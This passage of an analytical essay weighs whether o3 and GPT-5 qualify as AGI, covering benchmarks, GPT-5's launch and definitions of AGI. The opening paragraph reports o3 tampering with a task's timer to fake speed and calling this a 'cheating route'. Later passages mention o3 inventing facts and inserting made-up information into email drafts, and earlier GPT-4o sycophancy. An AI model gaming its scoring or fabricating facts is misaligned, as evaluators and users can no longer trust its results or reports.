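o3's result would have been slightly higher if METR had not caught it cheating. In one task, which was to make a computation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timer so that the recorded time was implausibly short. In another attempt, o3 described its method as a "cheating route" in a code comment. METR found such behaviour in between 1% and 2% of all attempts and scored those attempts as failures. Otherwise o3's total on one set of research tasks would have been well above that of human experts. Automatic scoring, which makes reasoning models so trainable, can therefore also make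 them look more capable than they are.

### Sums with up to a hundred digits

Colin Fraser, who had the idea behind the surgeon riddle that Mollick gave o3, tested the model on addition. The two numbers in each sum had from 40 to 100 digits, in steps of 10. Fraser gave o3 ten sums for each of the 49 pairs of lengths, and it got 87% of the 490 sums right.

Marcus cited this against Cowen and noted that countless other systems would score 100%. But he described the numbers as "two digit integers", which makes the result sound much worse than it was. The longer number in Fraser's sums had about 81 digits on average. If the mistakes were random, o3 got each digit right about 99.8% of the time, and many adults would do worse by hand. Oddly, o3 could have written a small program that never makes these mistakes, and Mowshowitz wondered why it didn't.

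Later research explains this kind of error better. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and other models, though not o3, a hundred sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that had to add unaided became less accurate as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes and about 90% of those by the best Claude and Gemini models in the study. In one, the model shifts one number a few places before adding. In the other, it carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10.

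GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It receives digits in groups of three, starting from the left, so a seven-digit number arrives as two full groups and a leftover digit. Children's arithmetic doesn't depend on grouping in this way. Still, the results suggest that GPT-5 has the right method but executes it imperfectly, since a model without a method for adding would not get 80 digits right in a row. A version of Gemini that could run code got nearly everything right and failed only when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

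Bie and colleagues conclude that models have weaknesses nobody can fully anticipate, and that patching these one at a time is not a promising way to build a reliable general-purpose system. This is a better argument against calling o3 AGI than the 87% figure, because users of a model that is excellent at calculus but unreliable at addition can't tell in advance where it will fail.

### Whether a general system can make such mistakes

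Cowen had already granted that o3 gets things wrong, so a list of its errors doesn't refute him. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and they also misremember, bluff and drop digits, so they wouldn't qualify either if one silly failure were disqualifying. Mollick thought the counterargument to Cowen might force us to wait for artificial superintelligence, because only then would an AI definitely outperform all humans at all tasks.

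That answer works well for addition but less well for invented facts and actions. A person who made a major error in one report out of five, and made up evidence when challenged, would soon lose the job even if the other four reports were clever, but would still be generally intelligent. People who use "AGI" to mean a system that can be left to do the work therefore have good reason not to call o3 AGI, while those who mean only broad intelligence do not.

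o3's failures on ARC-AGI-2 are harder to explain as slips, because a slip is an error on something the solver usually gets right. o3 failed about 97% of these puzzles with two attempts at each, so it mostly lacked the ability to solve them, at least when they were presented as rows of digits. A defender of the AGI claim would have to say that learning unfamiliar rules from a few examples isn't essential to general intelligence, or that coloured grids are a bad test of it. Cowen probably held something like the second view.

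None of these tests repeated Cowen's essay questions, and o3 could fail every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and still write about Bolaño better than a specialist. But its ARC-AGI-2 scores contradict his claim of "pretty much across the board", and its invented facts and actions make it riskier to judge an answer by how well it reads.

Other users had more mixed impressions of o3. In Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford calls it smarter than any other model he had used, but complains that it tried to sneak made-up information into his email drafts. Mowshowitz made o3 his favourite tool but was sure it was not AGI. He found its answers to Cowen's sample questions well referenced and detailed but basically obvious, and thought someone who knew the field could have written them with a workmanlike effort. He says Cowen values detail highly, and that detail is o3's greatest strength.

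One of Mowshowitz's readers then checked a detail in o3's answer about Burliuk, which said that early canvases had reportedly been used to patch chicken coops at a dacha outside Kyiv. The page o3 linked to said only that tenants at a dacha had let chickens damage the paintings. The mistake is small, but only someone who opened the link would have caught it.

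## GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and its disappointed reception

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and did not declare it AGI, though many people had expected it to. Kevin Okemwa, in Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, admitted to having expected OpenAI to announce AGI at the launch, and Marcus, in *GPT-5*, wrote that many people had sincerely expected the model to be AGI. The claim that GPT-5 was AGI was mostly an expectation, and people disagreed about what it meant when that expectation was not met.

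### Who raised the expectations

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people expected its successor about a year later, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI instead released a string of models under other names, including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. The name GPT-5 came to suggest a major advance because earlier whole-numbered models had brought one. Understanding AI recounts that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, GPT-3 could take on new tasks without retraining, and competitors needed a year to catch up with GPT-4.

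Altman encouraged these hopes. He called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again" and promised that GPT-5 would be smarter. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". Shortly before the launch he posted an image of the Death Star, the planet-destroying station in Star Wars, which got almost six million views. At the start of the launch livestream, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to perhaps a college student. He said GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

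OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave people another reason to watch for a declaration of AGI. Okemwa mentions a report that OpenAI might make one early, based on a coding agent, and so cut off Microsoft's access to its technology.

Altman had also described GPT-5 much more modestly. In February 2025 he wrote that it would combine many of OpenAI's existing technologies, including o3, so that ChatGPT users would no longer have to pick a model. At that point he planned not to release o3 separately, but in April he postponed GPT-5 and released o3. If he had kept to the February plan, the public would have first seen o3's abilities in GPT-5, and the step up from o1 would have looked much larger.

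### "Generally intelligent", but not AGI

Altman told reporters at a press briefing before the launch that GPT-5 "is clearly a model that is generally intelligent". But he added that, as most people define AGI, "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important".

The two halves sound contradictory, since an artificial system that is generally intelligent is literally an artificial general intelligence. Altman presumably meant that GPT-5 was broad but fell short of some threshold. He didn't say which definition he thought most people used. The one missing ability he named was learning continuously from what the model encountered after its release. Looking back to GPT-3, he judged GPT-5 to be "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like".

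This was more cautious than what others had already said about weaker models. Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, had claimed AGI on the basis of o1, and Cowen had claimed it for o3. In August 2025 OpenAI promised an expert in every subject, a claim large enough to lead to disappointment, but it did not announce AGI. Reports that it announced AGI and then failed to deliver it are therefore wrong.

### A router and two kinds of model

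OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system made up of a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, that takes the harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, how complex the question is, whether it needs tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on records of how people use it, including when they switch models by hand. Users who reach their limit get smaller versions of both models. Pro subscribers can also use GPT-5 pro, which uses more computing on each answer by working along several lines in parallel.

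On ARC Prize's puzzles, GPT-5 did far better than the released o3 but worse than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives the scores for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The LessWrong forum user tdko listed METR's estimates of the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

| | o3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
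|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 53% | about 68% | 65.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9% | about 16% | 9.9% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | $2.52 | $2 to $4 | $0.73 |
| METR's 50% task length | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 50 min | 2 h 17 min |

The o3 puzzle scores are for medium effort. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, or about twelve of the 120 puzzles, still far below the human average of 60%.

GPT-5 looks less impressive beside o3-preview, the version that OpenAI had shown in December 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3-preview had scored 71.7%. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 pro scored 88.4% and o3-preview had scored 87.7%. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, ten points below o3-preview's cheaper run. Someone who had followed the December announcement closely could reasonably think OpenAI had made little progress in eight months.

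One reason is that OpenAI had made the abilities cheap enough to sell. GPT-5 cost $0.51 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while o3-preview's cheaper run cost about $27 per puzzle at the price ARC Prize most recently assumed. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 also matched or beat the released o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens.

OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5's reasoning answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. When it removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. For anyone who had worried about o3's invented facts, this greater reliability was probably the most important improvement in the release, but it does not make an impressive livestream demonstration.

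OpenAI published one result that bears on its charter's definition of AGI. On an internal test with tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". Even if the test tasks represent whole jobs well, this result does not meet the charter's standard, because GPT-5 lost about half the comparisons and only tied some of the others.

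Outside testers mostly found GPT-5 to be a good model without a clear lead. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, reported that the model was level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA in Epoch AI's independent testing, and that it won a test of research skills by less than the margin of error. Its gain on FrontierMath was real but in line with the trend. Wildeford considered GPT-5 a small advance in intelligence but a huge improvement for ordinary people, and assumed that OpenAI had given up pursuing a big leap in intelligence.

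### What went wrong at the launch

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists misleading graphs of the model's performance, tight usage limits and a malfunctioning router among the faults of the first days. OpenAI had included the incorrect graphs in its own presentation, which promoted GPT-5 as an expert in everything. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News also criticized in detail a live demonstration in which GPT-5 wrote a program to illustrate the Bernoulli effect, a principle of fluid flow.

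The router hurt people's opinion of GPT-5 more than anything else. When it failed, it could send a hard question to the fast model, and the user had no easy way of telling. Many of the blunders people posted that week may therefore have come from a model that OpenAI never intended for such questions. Altman blamed the router for much of the trouble and said OpenAI had fixed it.

The loudest complaint was that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 signed a petition within days. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

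Many of these users missed GPT-4o's warmth, some of which was flattery. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. It then trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI warned in the launch announcement that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Some people were therefore disappointed by a deliberate change, and their disappointment is not evidence about the model's intelligence.

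Over dinner a week after the launch, Altman told a group of journalists, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," according to OODA Loop. He also said that business use of the models through OpenAI's programming interface had doubled within 48 hours. That increase shows that customers wanted the product, at least at its price, but neither it nor the petition shows how far the product was from AGI.

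### The argument that progress had stalled

Marcus argued that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 each as a radical advance over the previous model, but that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4 and did worse than it on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 also made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. It still broke the rules of chess, and it failed at pictures that had to show the parts of an object correctly, a task he thought anybody working in a bike shop could do better.

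Marcus blamed GPT-5's trouble with anything unlike its training data, a weakness he had also seen in o3 and had first described in neural networks in 1998. He cited a new Arizona State University study that called chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside a model's training distribution. If this weakness is built into the method, more data and computing won't remove it, and "pure scaling" cannot lead to AGI. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic models of the world.

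New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. Newport found GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. One reviewer had called it hard to complain about, which Newport thought was the sort of thing people say about a new iPhone. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that people had expected to discover something totally new in GPT-5 and hadn't.

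GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling alone still makes models much better, though, because OpenAI hadn't set out to build a much bigger model. Altman said that the company could have made "another giant model" but was short of chips to run it, so it aimed for one that was smart and cheap to use. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, fits Marcus's argument much better. OpenAI made it far larger than GPT-4 and trained it with far more computing power, and Altman introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that wouldn't excel on benchmarks. Understanding AI argued at the time that GPT-4.5 was the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5.

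Marcus's point about recurring mistakes is harder to dismiss. GPT-5 still invents facts, and a model that breaks the rules of chess lacks something that a child who plays the game has. But a weakness can become much less frequent without disappearing, as GPT-5's factual errors did. Marcus's argument holds only if the weakness remains large enough to matter, and one week of examples collected by disappointed users couldn't show that.

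A simpler flaw in New Scientist's comparison is that GPT-4 had already scored too high for GPT-5 to make an equal gain. According to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter, Alex Wilkins, which tests had shown a smaller leap. Wilkins named HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. On MMLU, the score rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. Obsolete replied that a model that starts at 86% can't gain another 42 points.

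Counting the remaining errors avoids this problem, and by that count GPT-5's improvement was bigger than GPT-4's. On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

### The argument that the name misled people

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4o and o3 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. But he objected to the baseline people used. They remembered waiting since GPT-4, but judged GPT-5 by how much it added to o3, which was less than four months old. Most of the gain since GPT-4 had already come from o1 and o3, and nobody counted it toward GPT-5.

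He quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought that models had improved more from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also quotes the commentator Peter Gostev, who went back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Obsolete reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming work, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65% (74.9% in OpenAI's own test).

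Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 more systematically and found dramatic improvements in both. But it chose tests that people were talking about at the time and that the older model struggled with, which more or less guarantees a big rise, and it called its own approach naive. Its better evidence is METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, because task length has no maximum score. GPT-4's task length was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

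Obsolete, working from slightly different figures, took this as a sign of a relative slowdown, while noting that GPT-5 had also arrived sooner after its predecessor. The adjustment is easy to make:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{months between the two models}}{\log_2(\text{growth factor})}$$

| Step | Months | Growth in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36 times | 6.6 months |
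| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25 times | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times | 6.4 months |

On this measure, progress had not slowed. GPT-5 was a small step beyond o3 because little time had passed between them, and the step was about as large as the trend predicted.

The last row is less reliable than the other two. METR's best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI model it tested that November, was 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. If GPT-5's estimate was similarly uncertain, noise could account for most of the difference between 92 and 137 minutes, but not for growth by a factor of 25.

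METR's tasks are also a narrow sample. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. GPT-5's results were uneven even within that sample. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The steady trend in software tasks is good evidence against the claim that AI in general had stopped improving, but it doesn't address Marcus's complaints about chess and pictures, which METR doesn't measure.

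The same data also counted against some optimists. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring, included a forecast in which task lengths grow faster and faster. It had the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's figure was 25 minutes, and in the discussion under tdko's post, a reader called β-redex could not see how any model would reach four hours in time. GPT-5 was about where a steady trend would put it, which was disappointing to anyone who had expected progress to accelerate sharply.

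### A solid model with an inflated name

Understanding AI took a position between the two camps. Its writer found GPT-5 the most capable model he had ever used, but not the breakthrough its name implied. He thought OpenAI should probably have given the name to o1, which was a dramatic improvement. By his account, the company needed to call something GPT-5 by early 2025 but had nothing that could meet expectations, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a product.

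Others made the same suggestion about o3. It is a fair test of the argument about a plateau. If OpenAI had named o3-preview GPT-5 in December 2024 and called the August system GPT-5.1, the models would have been identical, but few people would have written that AI had hit a wall. Marcus, who had taken o3's name as a sign of its limits in December, admitted in August that he had been deeply wrong to think OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

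Understanding AI did share the sceptics' suspicion that reasoning training might be reaching diminishing returns. It had seen no big jump in the six months before August, but thought it was hard to be sure.

Altman later defended GPT-5 in an interview with Wired. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5*, he argued that early critics had focused on the user experience and technical problems and overlooked the model's value for science, where it was already helping researchers in physics, biology and mathematics. He was largely right about the critics' focus, since petitions and router failures dominated the first week. His claim about the model's scientific value comes from someone with a commercial interest in it. His defence is also compatible with most of the complaints, because a few scientists could find GPT-5 very useful while nearly everyone else noticed no difference.

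### Confusing the level with the pace

Altman, Marcus and Mowshowitz all agreed that GPT-5 was not AGI, but the level AI had reached is a separate question from whether progress had stalled. If METR's task length kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, it would reach a 40-hour working week after about four doublings, at the start of 2028. Someone could therefore fully accept the trend and still say that GPT-5 was years from doing an ordinary job, even in software.

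People in Washington quickly took GPT-5's disappointing reception as a sign that AGI itself was overhyped. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". People who barely used AI asked Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Mowshowitz feared that the government would stop preparing for AGI because one product had disappointed.

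Obsolete went further and linked the disappointment to policy, noting that Trump's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post. Mowshowitz, who opposed the decision just as strongly, is more convincing. The administration had been putting market share first for months, so GPT-5 gave it a new talking point but probably changed little.

Press coverage also contributed to the disappointed reception. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. The newspaper left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that current systems were very limited compared with what was coming. It restored the sentence after Brundage complained.

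### ARC-AGI-2 after GPT-5

The claim that AI had hit a wall was a prediction. ARC-AGI-2 is a good way to test it because Marcus had cited GPT-5's score on that benchmark, and the score, 9.9%, left plenty of room to improve.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

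The second and third scores are from a list by IntuitionLabs, and the last is ARC Prize's figure, reproduced in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra are OpenAI's successors to GPT-5. Within seven months of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's best score had passed the human average of 60%, and within sixteen months it was close to the maximum.

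Poetiq builds software around other companies' models. Its system is what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, which proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback, and keeps revising. According to The Decoder, Poetiq later reported a score of 75% using GPT-5.2, but one observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to real work.

METR's measure kept rising as well. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. The notice suggests that the model was near that limit. If so, progress had been much faster than the old trend, which would have reached only about five and a half hours by then. The comparison is slightly inexact because METR (2026) had expanded its task set in January, more than doubling the number of long tasks. Epoch AI later found that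 the best score on its own capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the previous two.

So the prediction of a plateau was wrong, and later evidence has also counted against Understanding AI's milder suspicion of diminishing returns. Mowshowitz, Ball and Epoch AI interpreted the evidence of August 2025 better than the newspapers did.

Marcus's narrower thesis, that scaling *alone* won't produce AGI, still stands, partly because nobody has tested it. OpenAI's later models also depend on reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning, so a sceptic can credit their gains to something other than scale. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepted that the model looked like a real advance and felt vindicated because it wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. That is partly fair, since he had long argued that such descriptions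 were needed. But in 2025 he had offered them as the alternative to OpenAI's approach, and an OpenAI model later produced them.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't show that the later models are AGI either. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest with programs that run offline, and that the best reached 91.25%. As on ARC-AGI-1, a tiny specialised network did well. It had only 76 million parameters, was trained from scratch, and scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than three times GPT-5's score on ARC Prize's own test. Mowshowitz, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in the month it scored 95.8%, credited it with very high intelligence but found that it had great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

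## GPT-5 scored against a written definition, and the missing ability to keep learning

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the only missing ability Altman named was learning from experience after release. Two months later, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for a very similar ability. In the paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, listed human mental abilities and graded GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, where 100% would be AGI.

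### Ten abilities at 10% each

The paper defines AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at repeating digits are usually also good at repeating nonsense words, the two tests probably draw on the same ability.

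Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. These are the scores in the latest version of the paper:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the points for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound, most of images |
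| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All four points for avoiding made-up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of visual reasoning, half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and one came from culture. The other 12 came from handling images and sounds, on which GPT-4 had scored zero.

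The two kinds of long-term memory, retrieval and storage, are easy to confuse. Retrieval means recalling what the model learned in training, which GPT-5 does quickly, though it sometimes makes things up. Storage means keeping new information. The sample questions for storage ask for the name of a person the model met yesterday, the plot of a film it saw last weekend, or a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week.

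### How much of the score is judgment

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam with an answer key. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, and two graders may disagree. The lack of a fixed exam makes the score harder for a company to train for, but also harder to check. The graders used GPT-5 in its automatic mode, in which the router picks the model, so the 57% is a score for the product, not for OpenAI's strongest model.

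The grading is also coarse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, although OpenAI had found far fewer major errors in GPT-5's answers than in those of its earlier models. Those answers were written with web search available, which Hendrycks and his co-authors treat as a way around poor recall. Still, a scale that shows no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on this ability will miss some real progress.

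The paper weights the abilities equally but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are each worth one point. The total doesn't depend much on any one ability. Leaving out mathematics and rescaling would lower GPT-5's score to 52%, and doing the same with memory storage would raise it to 63%.

Aguilera Briones raises a more basic problem. Psychologists have shown that these tests measure certain abilities in people, but the tests may not measure the same abilities in a machine. A person who does well at calculus can usually tell which of two notes is higher, while GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for musical judgment. The ten abilities come from patterns in human scores, so a machine whose scores follow different patterns may not have the same ten. That is a good reason to doubt that 57% means "57% of the way to a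 human mind". It is a weaker objection to individual findings, such as a system's inability to remember yesterday's grocery list, because those don't depend on a theory of intelligence.

There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would score higher. The paper counts ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, so a model like it would probably get the points for induction that GPT-5 missed, but that would add only two points out of a hundred. The definition has also had little influence on later arguments. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, even Marcus used a different list of ten requirements when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

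### An average can hide a zero

Adding up points allows a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, punishes weak spots:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose one system scores 60 on each of four abilities, and another scores 100, 100, 35 and 5. Both have an ordinary average of 60. The first system's geometric mean is also 60, but the second's is only 36. If the second system's weakest score fell from 5 to 0, its ordinary average would fall only to about 59, but its geometric mean would fall to zero.

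In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated GPT-5's score in this way, starting from a total of 58%, one point above the total in the latest version. The geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, was 0%. Fourati's preferred measure averages over the range from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

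The 16% isn't very meaningful because it depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean exactly zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a millionth of the human level. With the latest scores, a millionth gives 15%, a hundredth would give 39%, and a billionth would give 8%.

Without memory storage, the geometric mean of GPT-5's other nine scores is 58%, not far below their ordinary average of 63%. So memory storage accounts for nearly all of the collapse in the geometric mean. If GPT-5 could store memories at 30% of the human level, a case that Fourati also considers, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

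Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic figure because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% for the standard model and 18% for GPT-5 pro. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-2 score has since risen above 95%, but that doesn't show that its models can now form long-term memories.

Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that the total can mislead. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. It is harder to say whether such a system could still be called generally intelligent. A person with severe amnesia may reason and talk as well as anyone, and most people would call them intelligent, but the amnesia would make it hard for them to hold down a job.

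### Why a released model stops learning

Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge from experience after training ends. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it learns, and companies normally don't change them once the model is in use. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that today's models are largely "frozen" after training (Gaurav, 2026).

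One obstacle to unfreezing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. If a company retrained a model on its invoices every night, the model might slowly get worse at French. Millions of customers also share one set of weights, so a lesson from one customer would affect all the others, and the developer would have to keep retesting the model. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek described also needs many attempts at each question and a program to check the answers, while a manager may say only once that a report was too formal.

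*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts the alternatives in one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is what the surrounding software has saved, $e$ is the latest experience, and $U$ is the procedure that learns from it. Learning changes the brain itself in people, but in current AI products $\theta$ stays the same and only $s$ changes.

There are three common ways to use $s$. A long context lets the model reread everything that has happened in a job, up to some limit. Saved notes carry a summary into the next session. Retrieval searches a larger store and pastes in the passages that look relevant. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. They also argue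 that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

This makes GPT-5's score of zero harder to interpret. A product that keeps good notes could pass many of the sample questions, including the one about the grocery list. A person who writes down a grocery list has also handled the task, but we wouldn't say their memory had improved. A grader has to decide whether notes count, which could change the score by several points. Notes help much less with a skill that nobody can put into words.

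### Patel and the saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that this gap matters in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive. But they stayed at five, while his human editors kept improving by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

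Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Users have to teach a language model as if the teacher sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had to read them and play Charlie Parker without having practised. No instructions would ever be good enough for that student to succeed.

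He did see models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the result, its later suggestions improved, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned. Summaries didn't fully solve this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compresses a long session into a summary, and afterwards it would often undo an improvement that had taken much effort, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

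Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He expected AI that could keep learning to matter enormously, because copies of one model could work in every job at once and pool what they learned.

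The saxophone example is somewhat loaded because playing takes muscle control and a good ear, which are hard to teach through text. Much office work, by contrast, depends on manuals and style guides, and a model can read a thousand pages of them before it starts. Patel's own editing work is a better example, because he never wrote down everything his editors know about his taste and probably couldn't.

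### What the replies disputed

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler called the problem a "Skill Issue" and thought the limits existed only for people who weren't fully using the technology. Better methods would probably have raised Patel's five out of ten. But Patel's complaint was that the score didn't improve with practice, and having a more skilled user doesn't change that.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz argued that once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done". A working setup can be copied and run forever, so the skill isn't lost as it is when a human editor leaves. For jobs that stay the same, these advantages could matter more than learning on the job.

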